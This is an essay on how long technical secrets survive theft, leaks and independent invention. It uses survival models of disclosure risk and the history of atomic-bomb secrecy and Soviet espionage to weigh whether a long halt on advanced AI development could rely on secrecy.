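# How long technical secrets survive espionage, leaks and independent invention

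## What counts as a technical secret, and when it has ended

A technical secret is knowledge of how to make or do something, which its holders try to keep from others. A holder is anyone who knows enough of it to give it away. People were keeping such secrets by about 1500 BC, when the earliest known formula for a pottery glaze was written in code on a Mesopotamian clay tablet (Quist, *Introduction to Classification*, the opening chapter of a handbook on US government secrecy). Governments have hidden war plans and diplomacy for millennia, but they did not widely classify weapons technology until the twentieth century.

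How long do such secrets last, and what ends them? Has any secrecy regime, meaning the laws, guards, oaths and habits by which a state, firm or guild keeps a body of secrets, held for centuries? These questions now bear on AI, because some people propose halting the development of more advanced AI for decades or indefinitely, and such a halt may depend on keeping knowledge from spreading. Even supporters doubt that it could hold forever. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a page on the companion website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for a ban, concludes that it could not, because given enough time, researchers would probably find much more efficient ways to create AI, or some rogue actor would get around the prohibition.

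How much time a ban could gain therefore depends partly on how long secrets last, and the history of older secrets is some of the little evidence there is. Using that evidence requires a clear definition of when a secret ends, because two historians can date the end of the same secret forty-five years apart, depending on whom they think it was supposed to exclude.

### Secrets that others can find for themselves

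The physicist Louis Ridenour told a Senate committee in February 1946 that the word "secret" covers two things. If Ridenour thinks of a number and refuses to tell it, nobody can work it out. If he knows how much uranium-235 a bomb needs and refuses to say, that means only "that you must find it out for yourself, without my help". *Subjective and Objective Secrets*, another chapter of Quist's handbook, which the Federation of American Scientists hosts, starts from this distinction. The date of an invasion is like Ridenour's number. A spy can carry it in a few words, anyone can understand it, the general can change it overnight, and it expires when the troops land. A scientific fact takes long reports to convey and a specialist to read them, and it is the same for everyone. Manufacturing methods resemble scientific facts in most of these ways, but several methods can usually do the same job,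 so a rival who never finds the first holder's method may find another that works as well.

Keeping technical knowledge secret can therefore delay other people and make them repeat the work, but it cannot prevent them from finding the answer themselves.

U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) counts theft, bribery and espionage as "improper means" of getting a firm's trade secret, but not independent derivation or reverse engineering, which is working out how to make a thing by studying it. The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.16 Trade Secret*, lists this condition alongside actual secrecy and commercial value. The condition matters outside court too. Plenty of useful knowledge stays with a few people because nobody else has asked for it, and its slow spread is no evidence about how well secrecy works.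 The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in Los Angeles Review of Books' *Restricted Data*, distinguishes secrets from such knowledge by intention. In his account, a secret is knowable, and someone may already know it, but the person asking does not have it.

### The four layers

A single technical secret usually has four parts, and an outsider can have some without the others:

- Feasibility knowledge: that the thing is possible at all.
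- The governing idea: the principle that makes it work.
- The recipe: designs, quantities, temperatures and other process settings.
- Tacit skill and equipment: what people learn by practice and documents do not carry, together with the tools and materials the work needs.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime atomic bomb project, gave Congress a similar division in October 1945, which FAS reprints. Groves said that some of the so-called secrets were established scientific facts and had never been secret. The second class was hundreds of practical problems, such as purifying metals, which other nations could solve if they spent the money, labor and time. The largest class was the skill of American workers and managers, which Groves did not think anyone else would have "in a hurry". He did not include feasibility, presumably because the whole world already knew that the bomb worked.

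The layers of a secret can be lost years apart. Suppose a pottery discovers a red glaze that survives the kiln. On the day it sells the first bowl, every rival who sees the bowl learns that such a glaze is possible. Two years later, a rival scrapes a broken bowl, finds copper, and guesses that a smoky kiln starved of air turns the copper red. In the ninth year, a clerk sells that rival the notebook with the proportions and firing times. The rival's pots still come out brown until the thirteenth year, when one of the pottery's kiln masters joins the rival. The fact that the glaze was possible stayed secret only until the first sale, while the general method stayed secret for two years, the written recipe for nine, and the kiln master's skill for thirteen. The order can vary, since a thief could copy the notebook before the first bowl goes on sale.

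Sometimes a single organization learns that something is possible before it learns how to do it. The Aperiodical describes a 1970 paper, "The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption", by James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The paper proposed what is now called public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. Ellis showed that this was possible but had no practical method. His colleague Clifford Cocks supplied one in 1973, about three years later.

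A US Supreme Court case, *Kewanee v. Bicron* (1974, reproduced by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property), illustrates the bottom layer. Harshaw, a company that grew synthetic crystals for detecting radiation, began in 1949 with crystals less than two inches across. By 1966, after spending more than $1 million, it could grow a 17-inch crystal, which nobody else had done. Former employees formed a competitor, Bicron, in August 1969, and by April 1970 Bicron had a 17-inch crystal too. The difference between Harshaw's 17 years and Bicron's eight months reflects how much knowledge and skill the employees took with them, and the courts found that they had used Harshaw's secret processes. An outside firm without such people would have needed longer, but the case doesn't show how much longer.

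### Secret from whom?

In the 1940s US Army codebreakers began to read Soviet messages in a project known as Venona. The Soviet Union learned of this through espionage, and the public heard of it in about 1995. By Quist's dates, the secret was kept from the Soviet Union for about five years after the first decipherment and from the American public for about 50.

The lifetime of a secret is the time from a discovery until a particular party it was kept from has the same knowledge, by whatever route. One secret can therefore have several lifetimes, and the longest is usually the one measured against the general public, who have no spies and often no particular interest in finding out. Famous examples of long secrecy tend to be secrets kept from the public. The Allies' success against German codes in the Second World War stayed out of public view until 1974, about 34 years after the break, but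 that figure alone does not establish what any particular government knew in the meantime.

Secrecy from everyone is the most demanding kind, because it ends as soon as any outsider gets the knowledge, whether an enemy, an ally or a graduate student. An AI ban that relied on secrecy would need something close to this, since it would have to keep the knowledge from every party capable of using it, not just one rival.

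### How a secret ends

FAS's *Security Classification of Information*, the handbook's chapter on how long classification should last, gives four ways in which an adversary comes to know classified information: independent discovery, accidental disclosure, deliberate disclosure by a spy or leaker, and official declassification. Trade-secret law adds reverse engineering. For comparing cases, five endings are convenient:

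- Theft: an outsider takes the knowledge, through a spy, a burglary or a computer intrusion.
- Leak: a holder lets it out, on purpose or by mistake, without the regime's permission.
- Reverse engineering: a rival gets hold of the product and works backward.
- Independent invention: someone reaches the same result without access to the first holder's knowledge.
- Deliberate release: the holders publish, license, patent or declassify.

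Some cases fit more than one category. What Bicron's founders did could count as theft or as a leak, depending on how much weight one gives to the agreements they had signed. A leak can also reach the rival and the public on the same day. Herbert Yardley, who was mainly responsible for breaking Japan's diplomatic code in 1921, described the work in a book ten years later, and Congress responded in 1933 with a law against such disclosures.

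The holders of a secret can also lose the knowledge themselves. The last kiln master may die without an apprentice, or a factory may close and leave notes that omit a step everyone on the floor knew. No outsider has learned the secret, so its lifetime has not ended in the ordinary sense, but nobody can make the product any more. FAS remarks that the only ways to keep information absolutely secret are to tell no one and to use "the Captain Kidd method", named after the pirate who in legend killed the men who had helped him bury his treasure. Both methods bring the holders close to losing the secret. A list of long-lived secrets should record lost ones separately, because they can be mistaken for well-kept ones.

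### Lifetime, lead time and legal life

Lead time is how long the first holder has a capability before a rival does. It can differ from the lifetime of the secret, though writers on classification often use the phrase for the period during which secrecy keeps information about a weapon from an adversary. An inventor who patents a method publishes it in full and receives the sole right to use it, for 17 years under the law that the Supreme Court was considering in 1974. Publication ends the secret's lifetime, but the lead continues for years, at least where the patent law applies. Harshaw got a similar remedy. Bicron already had the processes, but the courts forbade it to use 20 of the 40 that Harshaw claimed as secrets until they became public or Bicron obtained them from a legitimate source.

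Ridenour thought that states should rely more on staying ahead than on secrecy. For scientific knowledge, he recommended "security by achievement", which meant letting scientists talk freely and keeping the lead by working faster. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the US Department of Defense adopted, or at least seriously considered, a similar policy in 1971 for fields in which the country was already superior and needed to keep its lead.

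Conversely, a secret can give its holders little lead. GCHQ had public-key cryptography years before anyone published it, but Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* points out that the first military device to use the technique, the American STU-III, dates from the 1980s, long after academics had discovered it independently. An advantage can also vanish before a rival has copied anything. When Germany first fired a torpedo that homed in on propeller noise, the Allies had advance information and already had countermeasures in place.

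A third quantity is how long information stays legally classified, which follows a separate schedule. Obama (2009), in *Executive Order 13526*, told officials who could not name an earlier date to mark information for declassification after 10 years, or up to 25 if it was sensitive enough. Agencies could exempt some material until 50 or 75 years, and in approved cases beyond. Under the order, no information may stay classified indefinitely. An unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify information, however, so a document can remain legally secret after it has leaked to the public. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* explains that nuclear weapons information is the main exception to the executive order system, because it falls under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Such data are "born classified" and can "live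 forever", in phrases that FAS repeats.

A document can stay classified long after a rival has learned the secret in it. CIA's *Secret Writing* (2016) describes six documents on invisible ink from 1917 and 1918 that the agency released only in 2011. One of them, in French and dated June 14, 1918, gives the formula for the Germans' ink. Germany's enemies therefore knew that secret before the war ended, yet the United States kept the document classified for another 93 years. Some of the techniques may have stayed useful for part of that time; the agency's director credited the release to "recent advancements in technology". Aftergood's *CIA Declassifies Documents from World War I* (2011) reported that the agency presented the episode as a sign that declassification was working properly. A declassification date is still very poor evidence of when a rival learned something.

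### Three hard cases

Coca-Cola has never published its formula, which is a trade secret, but any competent drinks firm can make a cola. The exact recipe may well still be secret, although outsiders could hardly confirm a match if they had one. However, the recipe is partly like Ridenour's number, one of many choices that would have worked, and the useful ability, making a drink of that kind, spread long ago. When judging whether secrecy can keep a capability from others, it is sensible to count a secret as over once a rival can make something that does the same job, even if the original formula remains unpublished. A brand may need the exact formula, but a weapons program or an AI laboratory rarely would.

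Nuclear weapons raise the opposite difficulty. The general principle has been public since 1945, yet most states still could not build one quickly. The two upper layers of the secret are gone and the recipe is partly gone, but the bottom layer remains. Calling the weapon "still secret" would credit secrecy with the effects of other barriers. According to FAS, secrecy can protect facts and methods, but keeping industrial skills and strategic materials from an adversary takes other measures, such as export controls. Quist adds that an old rifle design loses its sensitivity when a better one arrives, but a crude nuclear weapon would suit a terrorist group nearly as well as a sophisticated one, so old methods of producing nuclear material still need protection. Knowledge that no longer gives a state a lead over a great power can therefore still be dangerous if others obtain it.

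When two parties make the same discovery separately and both hide it, each party's secret from the other ends, by the definition above, on the day of the second discovery, though neither knows it. Public-key cryptography came close to this. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who worked on it in the open, did not know of the GCHQ research, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie*. Cocks had reached essentially the RSA method, still the best-known form of the technique, four years before the three academics whose initials it bears. GCHQ kept quiet until 1997, according to NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*. Cocks's method was therefore secret from the public for four years, although a historian who knew only the British side would count 24.

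That correction is possible only because the academics published. The US National Security Agency has sometimes claimed that it, too, had public-key cryptography before hearing of it from the British or the press, but Schneier on Security found no way to tell whether that was true. If the RSA inventors had worked for another agency that kept their work secret, the recorded lifetime of the British secret would still be 24 years. Undisclosed independent inventions of this kind make secrets look longer-lived than they were.

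## How to estimate how long a secret will last

Officials who classify a document are supposed to say when it can stop being secret, so governments have a practical reason to estimate how long secrets last. The best-known estimate comes from the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the US Department of Defense. The physicist Frederick Seitz chaired its Task Force on Secrecy, whose members included Edward Teller, a leading developer of the hydrogen bomb. The task force guessed that tightly controlled information would stay secret for perhaps five years on average. It advised the department not to rely on secrecy for more than one year for vital information. The task force was more pessimistic in the report's summary, which FAS quotes, than in the body. There it called even five years unlikely for classified information in general.

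The task force cited a few cases. The Soviet Union had learned of the wartime atomic bomb work very quickly, and Britain and China soon developed hydrogen bombs despite elaborate American and Soviet secrecy. It also said that nobody had ever managed to hide a truly important discovery, such as the fact that an atomic bomb works. In these cases great powers were pursuing the secrets they wanted most, and the last case concerns knowing that something is feasible, which is the hardest kind of knowledge to keep secret. The members were also arguing for less secrecy, since they thought the department could benefit from classifying as much as 90 percent less technical information.

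Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research during the Second World War, had taken the opposite view in a speech to newspaper editors in April 1948. He said that the claim that no secret can be kept very long "flies in the face of the facts" (reprinted in Coolidge, Fechteler and colleagues, 1956). His first example was asdic, an early name for sonar, which detects submarines by sending out pulses of sound. He said the Germans knew nothing of its years of development and lost U-boats for a long time as a result, which gave Allied shipyards time to expand. His second example was the existence of the atomic bomb project, which he said had not leaked.

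Holders who believe their secret is intact may not yet have found out that it leaked. Bush offered no evidence from the German side about asdic. His remarks about the bomb concerned wartime enemies, and the Soviet Union was then an ally. Officials on the bomb project had also been too confident. A page of the project's internal history, written in 1944, mistakenly recorded that they had stopped any substantial amount of information from reaching foreign spies (Aftergood, 2014).

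William Shurcliff, a physicist who advised Bush's office, was optimistic for a different reason. *Shurcliff on Secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes a memo of December 1944 in which he drew on his work with captured information about enemy technology. The Allies had plenty of fragments from prisoners, neutrals and agents, but they lacked the important engineering data on weapons such as the V-1 flying bomb until they captured reasonably intact specimens. Shurcliff inferred that detailed data on secret devices might stay out of enemy hands for "years — perhaps decades". His examples show delays within a single war, so the estimate of decades was an extrapolation. He also did not know how many spies were at Los Alamos.

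These men were making judgments from long experience, without counting anything, and they had different kinds of secret in mind. John Foster, the Pentagon research director who had asked for the task force's report, told a Senate subcommittee in 1974 that there could be "no magic formula" for how many years to keep something classified, according to FAS.

### A survival model

A simple model at least makes the guesses comparable. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per year that a secret still intact will end in that year. If h is 0.1 and never changes, about nine secrets in ten get through the first year, nine-tenths of those get through the second, and so on. If the risk runs evenly through the year, the share of secrets still intact after t years is

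S(t) = exp(−ht)

where exp is the exponential function. Half of the secrets end within about 0.69/h years, which is the half-life, and the average lifetime is 1/h. Radioactive atoms follow the same formula. It has the odd implication that a secret that has already lasted 40 years has the same prospects as a new one.

To survive, a secret has to escape theft, leaks and independent invention. If the three risks are independent, the chances of escaping each one multiply, which means that the hazard rates add:

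h = h(theft) + h(leak) + h(invention)

Suppose the annual risk of losing a secret is 0.05 from espionage, 0.03 from leaks and 0.02 from independent invention. The total is 0.1, which gives a half-life of about seven years. Preventing all espionage would only double that, to about 14 years, because the other two risks would remain. If the secret is in a product on sale, reverse engineering adds a fourth risk to the total.

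The task force's average of five years corresponds to h = 0.2. At that rate, half of all tightly held secrets would no longer be secret after three and a half years, and about one in 22,000 would last 50 years. The task force gave no estimate for 50 years, and the one-in-22,000 figure comes from assuming that the hazard rate stays constant.

### Counting the holders

An appendix to Quist's handbook, *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure*, builds part of the hazard from the number of people who know the secret. If each of N holders has the same small chance, k, of deliberately giving it to a hostile government, the chance that one of them does so is

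P = k × N

Quist estimated k at about 1 in 100,000, based on the number of Americans with security clearances who had been publicly exposed as spies in recent decades. He warned that the true value might be ten times higher or lower.

Quist gave no time unit for k. It could be the risk over a whole career, since a spy needs to hand over the secret only once. But he also suggested that officials might review a secret once its holders had accumulated a certain number of person-years of knowing it, which makes sense only if the risk builds up over time. Treating k as a yearly rate is therefore an assumption, and a pessimistic one, because the same risk spread over a 30-year career would be one-thirtieth as large each year.

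On that assumption, a secret with 10,000 holders has a hazard rate of 0.1 per year, which gives it a half-life of about seven years and a less than 1% chance of lasting 50 years. For a 90% chance of lasting 100 years, the hazard rate must be about 0.001, which allows roughly 105 holders. The formula depends only on the number of holders multiplied by the number of years, so a 90% chance of success allows about 10,500 person-years, whether that is 105 people for a century or 1,050 people for a decade. Given Quist's tenfold margin of error, the limit for a century could be anywhere from about 10 to 1,050 people.

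Counts of detected spies give a rough check on k. Quist notes that the Department of Defense had 93 detected spies on record for the ten years from about 1978 to 1988. GAO (1987), the audit office of the US Congress, gave the department's estimate that about 4.1 million military, civilian and industry personnel had clearances at the start of fiscal year 1985. Together, these figures give about 2.3 detected spies per million cleared people per year, which is less than a quarter of Quist's 1 in 100,000 if his figure is a yearly rate. Over the full ten years, the rate is about 1 in 44,000, so Quist's figure lies between the yearly and ten-year rates.

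Using other counts of cleared people makes little difference to the yearly rate. GAO (1985) put the number across the government at about 4.3 million in March 1985, excluding NSA and CIA staff. It had fallen to about 3.2 million by the end of 1987, according to GAO's *Information and Personnel Security*, mainly because the Department of Defense had been cutting clearances. These counts give a rate between 2.2 and 2.9 per million.

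At 2.3 per million a year, the secret with 10,000 holders has a half-life of about 30 years and a 32% chance of lasting 50. About 460 people could share a secret with a 90% chance of it lasting a century. These estimates are probably too optimistic, because the rate counts only spies who were caught. John Walker betrayed the US Navy for 20 years before his arrest in 1985 (Herbig, 2017, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*). On the other hand, spies give away only some of the secrets within their reach, so the rate overstates the chance that a particular secret is lost.

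Holders can also give a secret away by accident. Quist thought the main danger might be colleagues discussing their work where others can overhear them, in carpools, airport lounges or bars. The number of pairs who could have such a conversation grows roughly with the square of the number of holders. A group of 100 people contains 4,950 pairs, and a group of 1,000 contains 499,500. Dividing the 1,000 into ten isolated groups of 100 cuts the total to 49,500. Groves divided the wartime bomb project this way, though his aim was to limit what any one spy could learn.

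Nobody knows the other quantities in this calculation. Suppose that each pair among 100 holders talks once a year in a public place. The highest values in Quist's ranges are a 1 in 100 chance that the pair reveals something secret, a 1 in 10 chance that an outsider hears it, and a 1 in 100 chance that the outsider passes it to a foreign government. The hazard rate is then about 0.05 a year, 50 times what the same 100 people contribute as potential spies. With his lowest values, the rate is ten million times smaller. Quist said that the uncertainties were too great for officials to base a decision on the equations.

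### Grimes's leak model

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) uses nearly the same model to test whether large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could have stayed secret. Each conspirator has a chance p of leaking the plot in a given year, on purpose or by accident, and a single leak exposes it. With N conspirators, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which Grimes used as the hazard rate. For small groups this is almost exactly p × N, as in Quist's formula.

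Grimes estimated p from three exposed scandals:

- The NSA's PRISM program of internet surveillance, which Edward Snowden revealed after about six years. Grimes counted 30,000 people, the agency's entire staff.
- The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. Grimes counted 25 years from 1947 and 6,700 people.
- Unsound forensic work at the FBI, which came out six years after a scientist there began to complain. Grimes counted 500 people.

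Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, and solved for p. The first two cases give about 4 in a million per person per year, and the third gives 245 in a million, 60 times as much. He used the lowest figure so that his estimates would favor the conspirators. At that rate, a group that wants to keep its risk of exposure under 5% can have at most 2,531 members for five years, 251 for 50 years and 125 for a century. A moon-landing hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have a 95% chance of coming out within 3.7 years.

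Three days after the paper was published, the reader nmrqip pointed out a mathematical error in a comment titled *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016). Grimes had also modeled one-off plots whose members gradually die. He put the shrinking number of conspirators into an equation that works only when the number is constant, so the model treated the group at each date as if it had always been that small. In one example, the chance that a plot by 5,000 conspirators had been exposed rose to 38% after 29 years and then fell. The chance of exposure by a given date cannot fall over time, because an exposed plot cannot become secret again.

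Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed this by adding up the hazard year by year:

L(t) = 1 − exp(−∫φ dt)

Here L is the chance of exposure by time t, φ is the hazard rate at each moment, and the integral runs from zero to t. Under the corrected formula, deaths in the group slow the rise in risk but do not reverse it. The main results did not change because they assumed a group of constant size. Grimes used the corrected formula in later work on COVID-19 conspiracy theories.

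Even with a correct formula, Grimes's estimates would rest on weak data. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that Grimes had only three cases, all American, and that the numbers of people involved were guesses. Perhaps a few hundred people at the NSA knew about PRISM, or only tens. The editor of Grimes's paper replied in the comments that three estimates were an improvement, since there had been none before. That is fair, but the estimates are for scandals, and people who expose wrongdoing to the public have different motives from an engineer who sells a process to a rival.

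The table applies the plain survival model to each of the yearly rates.

| Source of the rate | Yearly chance per holder | Half-life with 10,000 holders | Chance of lasting 50 years with 10,000 holders | Holders allowed for a 90% chance of 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quist, read as yearly | 10 in a million | 7 years | 0.7% | 105 |
| Detected spies, about 1978–88 | 2.3 in a million | 30 years | 32% | 460 |
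| Grimes, lowest case | 4.1 in a million | 17 years | 13% | 260 |
| Grimes, highest case | 245 in a million | 3 months | practically zero | 4 |

Given the quality of the evidence, the first three rows are surprisingly close, and some of that is probably luck. If only 300 people knew about PRISM, Grimes's lowest rate would be 100 times too low for that case.

### The secrets missing from the sample

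Any estimate from known cases faces a deeper objection, which Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, takes from the philosopher David Coady. Nobody can give an example of a secret that is still being kept, however many there are, so we can count the secrets that came out but do not know what fraction of the total they are.

The resulting error can be large. Imagine 100 secrets that all begin in the same year, each with a true hazard rate of 0.02, so that their average lifetime is 50 years. After 20 years, about 33 have come out and 67 are intact. A historian who can see only the 33 finds that they lasted nine years on average and infers a hazard rate of about 0.11, more than five times the true rate. Dividing the 33 endings by the total number of years that the 100 secrets stayed secret over that period, about 1,650, gives the correct rate of 0.02. Medical researchers use this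 method when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, but the historian can't use it without a list of the intact secrets.

Grimes conceded that relying on exposed cases might make his estimate of p too high. He thought his other, cautious choices more than made up for this, and added that even small conspiracies such as Watergate had come out quickly. But Watergate is also an exposed case, so citing it has the same problem.

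The record also omits secrets that were leaked or stolen without detection, which distorts it in the other direction. Coolidge and colleagues told the Secretary of Defense that they could not judge how serious unauthorized disclosures were because they could examine only the known ones. They suspected that the unknown ones were the worst, since those probably included real espionage. A secret stolen without detection, like one reinvented without disclosure, still looks intact. Estimates from exposed scandals therefore tend to make secrets look too short-lived, and counts of detected spies too long-lived, by amounts nobody knows.

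Assuming that all holders are alike also affects the estimate, especially over long periods. Suppose half of all secrets belong to careful groups with a hazard rate of 0.01 a year and half to careless groups with a rate of 0.19. About 30% of the secrets would survive 50 years, nearly all of them held by the careful groups, but a model that used the average rate of 0.1 would predict under 1%. This difference between groups may partly explain why some secrets with thousands of holders, such as the Allied codebreaking of the Second World War, stayed out of public view for decades. An average rate is also a poor guide to how long an unusually strict regime could keep a secret.

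Holders also do not act independently. Colleagues share loyalties and grievances, so leaks may come in clusters. For the same average number of leaks, clustering leaves more secrets intact than the model predicts. But a single upheaval can end many secrets at once, and leak rates from calm years would not include it. Holders may also be more likely to leak when the group is large. Quist cites an official who said that the Justice Department would probably not investigate a leak if several hundred people had access to the information, because there were too many to question. If leakers know this, the risk per holder rises with the number of holders, and widely shared secrets tend to leak sooner than the formula predicts.

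One leak often does not end a secret. Hagen points out that an AT&T technician, Mark Klein, described the NSA's access to the company's data in 2006, and that two NSA employees also came forward before Snowden, with little effect. Snowden had documents to prove his claims. Peter Buxtun tried several times to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded. Aftergood reported more than 1,500 leaks from the wartime bomb project. If the model counts every disclosure as fatal, it underestimates how long secrets last. This matters particularly for technical secrets, because a leak may reveal only one of their layers. However, a foreign intelligence service needs less proof than a newspaper and can piece the fragments together over several years.

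Finally, every calculation based on the number of holders leaves out independent invention, which does not depend on how many people know the secret. Counts of how often researchers independently make the same discovery can help to estimate that risk, just as surveys of firms can help to estimate the risk that industrial processes leak. FAS notes that the general advance of science may lead others to the same information, so the risk may well grow as the surrounding field catches up, though the simple model holds it constant. Even if the risk stays at 1% a year, a secret whose holders never talk has only a 37% chance of lasting a century.

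## Theft by spies: the atomic bomb, 1939 to 1949

Soviet spies sent Moscow a description of the American plutonium bomb before the United States first tested it in July 1945. The Soviet Union exploded a close copy on August 29, 1949. The design stayed secret from the Soviet government for a few months at most, but the American lead lasted four years. How much longer the lead would have lasted without the spies is still disputed.

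The first people who tried to keep the secret were physicists, and they began before any government took much interest.

### The attempt to stop publication

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron makes a nucleus release more neutrons, which do the same to other nuclei. He feared that it could power a bomb. He patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 proposed that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists were unenthusiastic about the proposal. They thought the reaction would not work, which was true of the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind, and they suspected that he wanted the patent for money.

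In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. A chain reaction was possible if each split, or fission, released enough new neutrons. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was working on the same question. He warned that bombs might follow and said he would cable if the Americans agreed on any restrictions. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, about his own fission experiments, and did not mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

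The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on March 16, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, and then asked the journal to hold them. On March 31 Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Authors would still send papers to journals to prove who was first, but the journals would not print them. Copies would go privately to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington supported the plan, and the editor of the *Physical Review* was helping.

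Joliot-Curie refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, and his group could hardly believe that everyone would keep a pact that, as far as they knew, was the idea of two refugees. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. They had also read a news release that wrongly said the Washington group had already announced the same discovery. On April 22 *Nature* printed their estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments, and it may have prompted similar letters in the Soviet Union.

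Weart thinks Szilard's secrecy plan came "within an inch of success". Even if it had succeeded, it would have hidden less than Szilard hoped, because, according to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), the general prospect of a fission bomb was already "common knowledge" in 1939. But only the Paris and Columbia groups were running the crucial experiment then, so their silence could plausibly have delayed everyone else by some months.

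The physicists kept secrets better in 1940, after war had broken out in Europe. Szilard withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor. Fermi's measurements showed that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that sufficiently pure graphite could serve in a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but Columbia's George Pegram persuaded him to keep the figure secret. German scientists later made the measurement themselves, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Soviet scientists also neglected carbon at first. Withholding Fermi's figure may have slowed Germany more than any other act of atomic secrecy, but only because the Germans' own measurement was wrong.

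The arrangement still had gaps. Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element, later called plutonium. On June 15, 1940, two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the process Turner had described, because they had not seen its connection with fission. After protests, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a committee to review American fission papers before publication, and within weeks he had the field under complete censorship without any government involvement. Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because he needed the agreement of editors and scientists in only one country, and they could see France collapsing.

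### What the silence gave away

Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. In 1942 he noticed that nobody abroad was citing this work, or publishing on fission at all. He concluded that the Americans must be working on a bomb in secret (Wellerstein 2013, *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*). Flerov wrote to several scientists and officials and eventually to Stalin, warning that once the West had a bomb it would be too late to argue about who had let Soviet work lapse. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Georgy Flerov*).

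TIME reported the "voluntary censorship" of American scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it now came out once a month instead of twice. German physicists could also see the gap in the journals, but they apparently drew no conclusion from it. Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, remarked on it only in 1945, when he was a prisoner in England.

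Flerov's inference shows how secrecy can reveal that something is feasible, or at least that someone else takes the possibility seriously. It was probably not decisive, because the Soviet government already had better evidence. In July 1941 Britain's MAUD committee had reported that a uranium bomb was possible and might take only a few years. The report was in Moscow by October. The historian David Holloway names John Cairncross, a British official, as the spy who supplied it (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *David Holloway’s Interview*, 2018).

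The Soviet government did nothing with the British material for almost a year. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the material was a trap. Stalin ordered a small research project only on September 28, 1942, after more information had arrived by another route. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who was to lead the project, saw the MAUD report that autumn and found the bomb much more feasible than he had thought. The British secret had therefore reached Soviet intelligence after three months but took more than a year to reach Kurchatov, the Soviet scientist who most needed it.

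### The Manhattan Project and its spies

The Manhattan Project employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. General Groves divided the work so that most of them knew only their own part, and many workers at the plants in Tennessee and Washington State did not know what they were making. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, the color of a badge showed how much its wearer was allowed to know. Bernstein's *Secrets* describes blue badges for clerks, red for technicians and secretaries, and white for those with access to the technical secrets. But the director, Robert Oppenheimer, held a weekly colloquium for everyone with a white badge. This presumably helped the scientists solve problems, but it also let any spy among them learn about work well beyond his own.

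Security officers read letters and listened to telephone calls but caught no spy at Los Alamos, according to *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015). The spies were volunteers who did their normal jobs well. Klaus Fuchs was a committed Communist who had fled Germany. Hans Bethe, a senior colleague, stressed how hard Fuchs had worked for the Americans and the British as well as the Russians.

Five men on the project are known to have helped Soviet intelligence:

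| Spy | Job | Knowledge passed | When | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist in Britain, New York and Los Alamos | Theory of uranium enrichment, the physics and design of the plutonium bomb, production rates | 1941 to 1949 | Confessed in January 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos | The principle of the plutonium bomb and work on it | From late 1944 | FBI suspected him by the early 1950s; the public learned in the 1990s |
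| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos | Rough sketches of parts from his workshop | 1945 | Arrested in June 1950 |
| George Koval | Army radiation-safety technician in Tennessee and Ohio | How the plants made nuclear materials | About 1944 to 1946 | FBI investigated in the 1950s; Russia honored him publicly in 2007 |
| Oscar Seborer | Army engineer at Los Alamos | Not known; he worked on electrical equipment for the bomb | Probably 1944 to 1946 | FBI learned of him in the 1950s; historians named him in 2019 |

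At Quist's rate of one spy per 100,000 holders, the whole workforce would have included about one spy, but Los Alamos alone, with a few thousand staff, had four. Historians have argued for years over whether there was another, code-named Perseus. Wellerstein says Perseus could be real, a hoax or a mistranslation.

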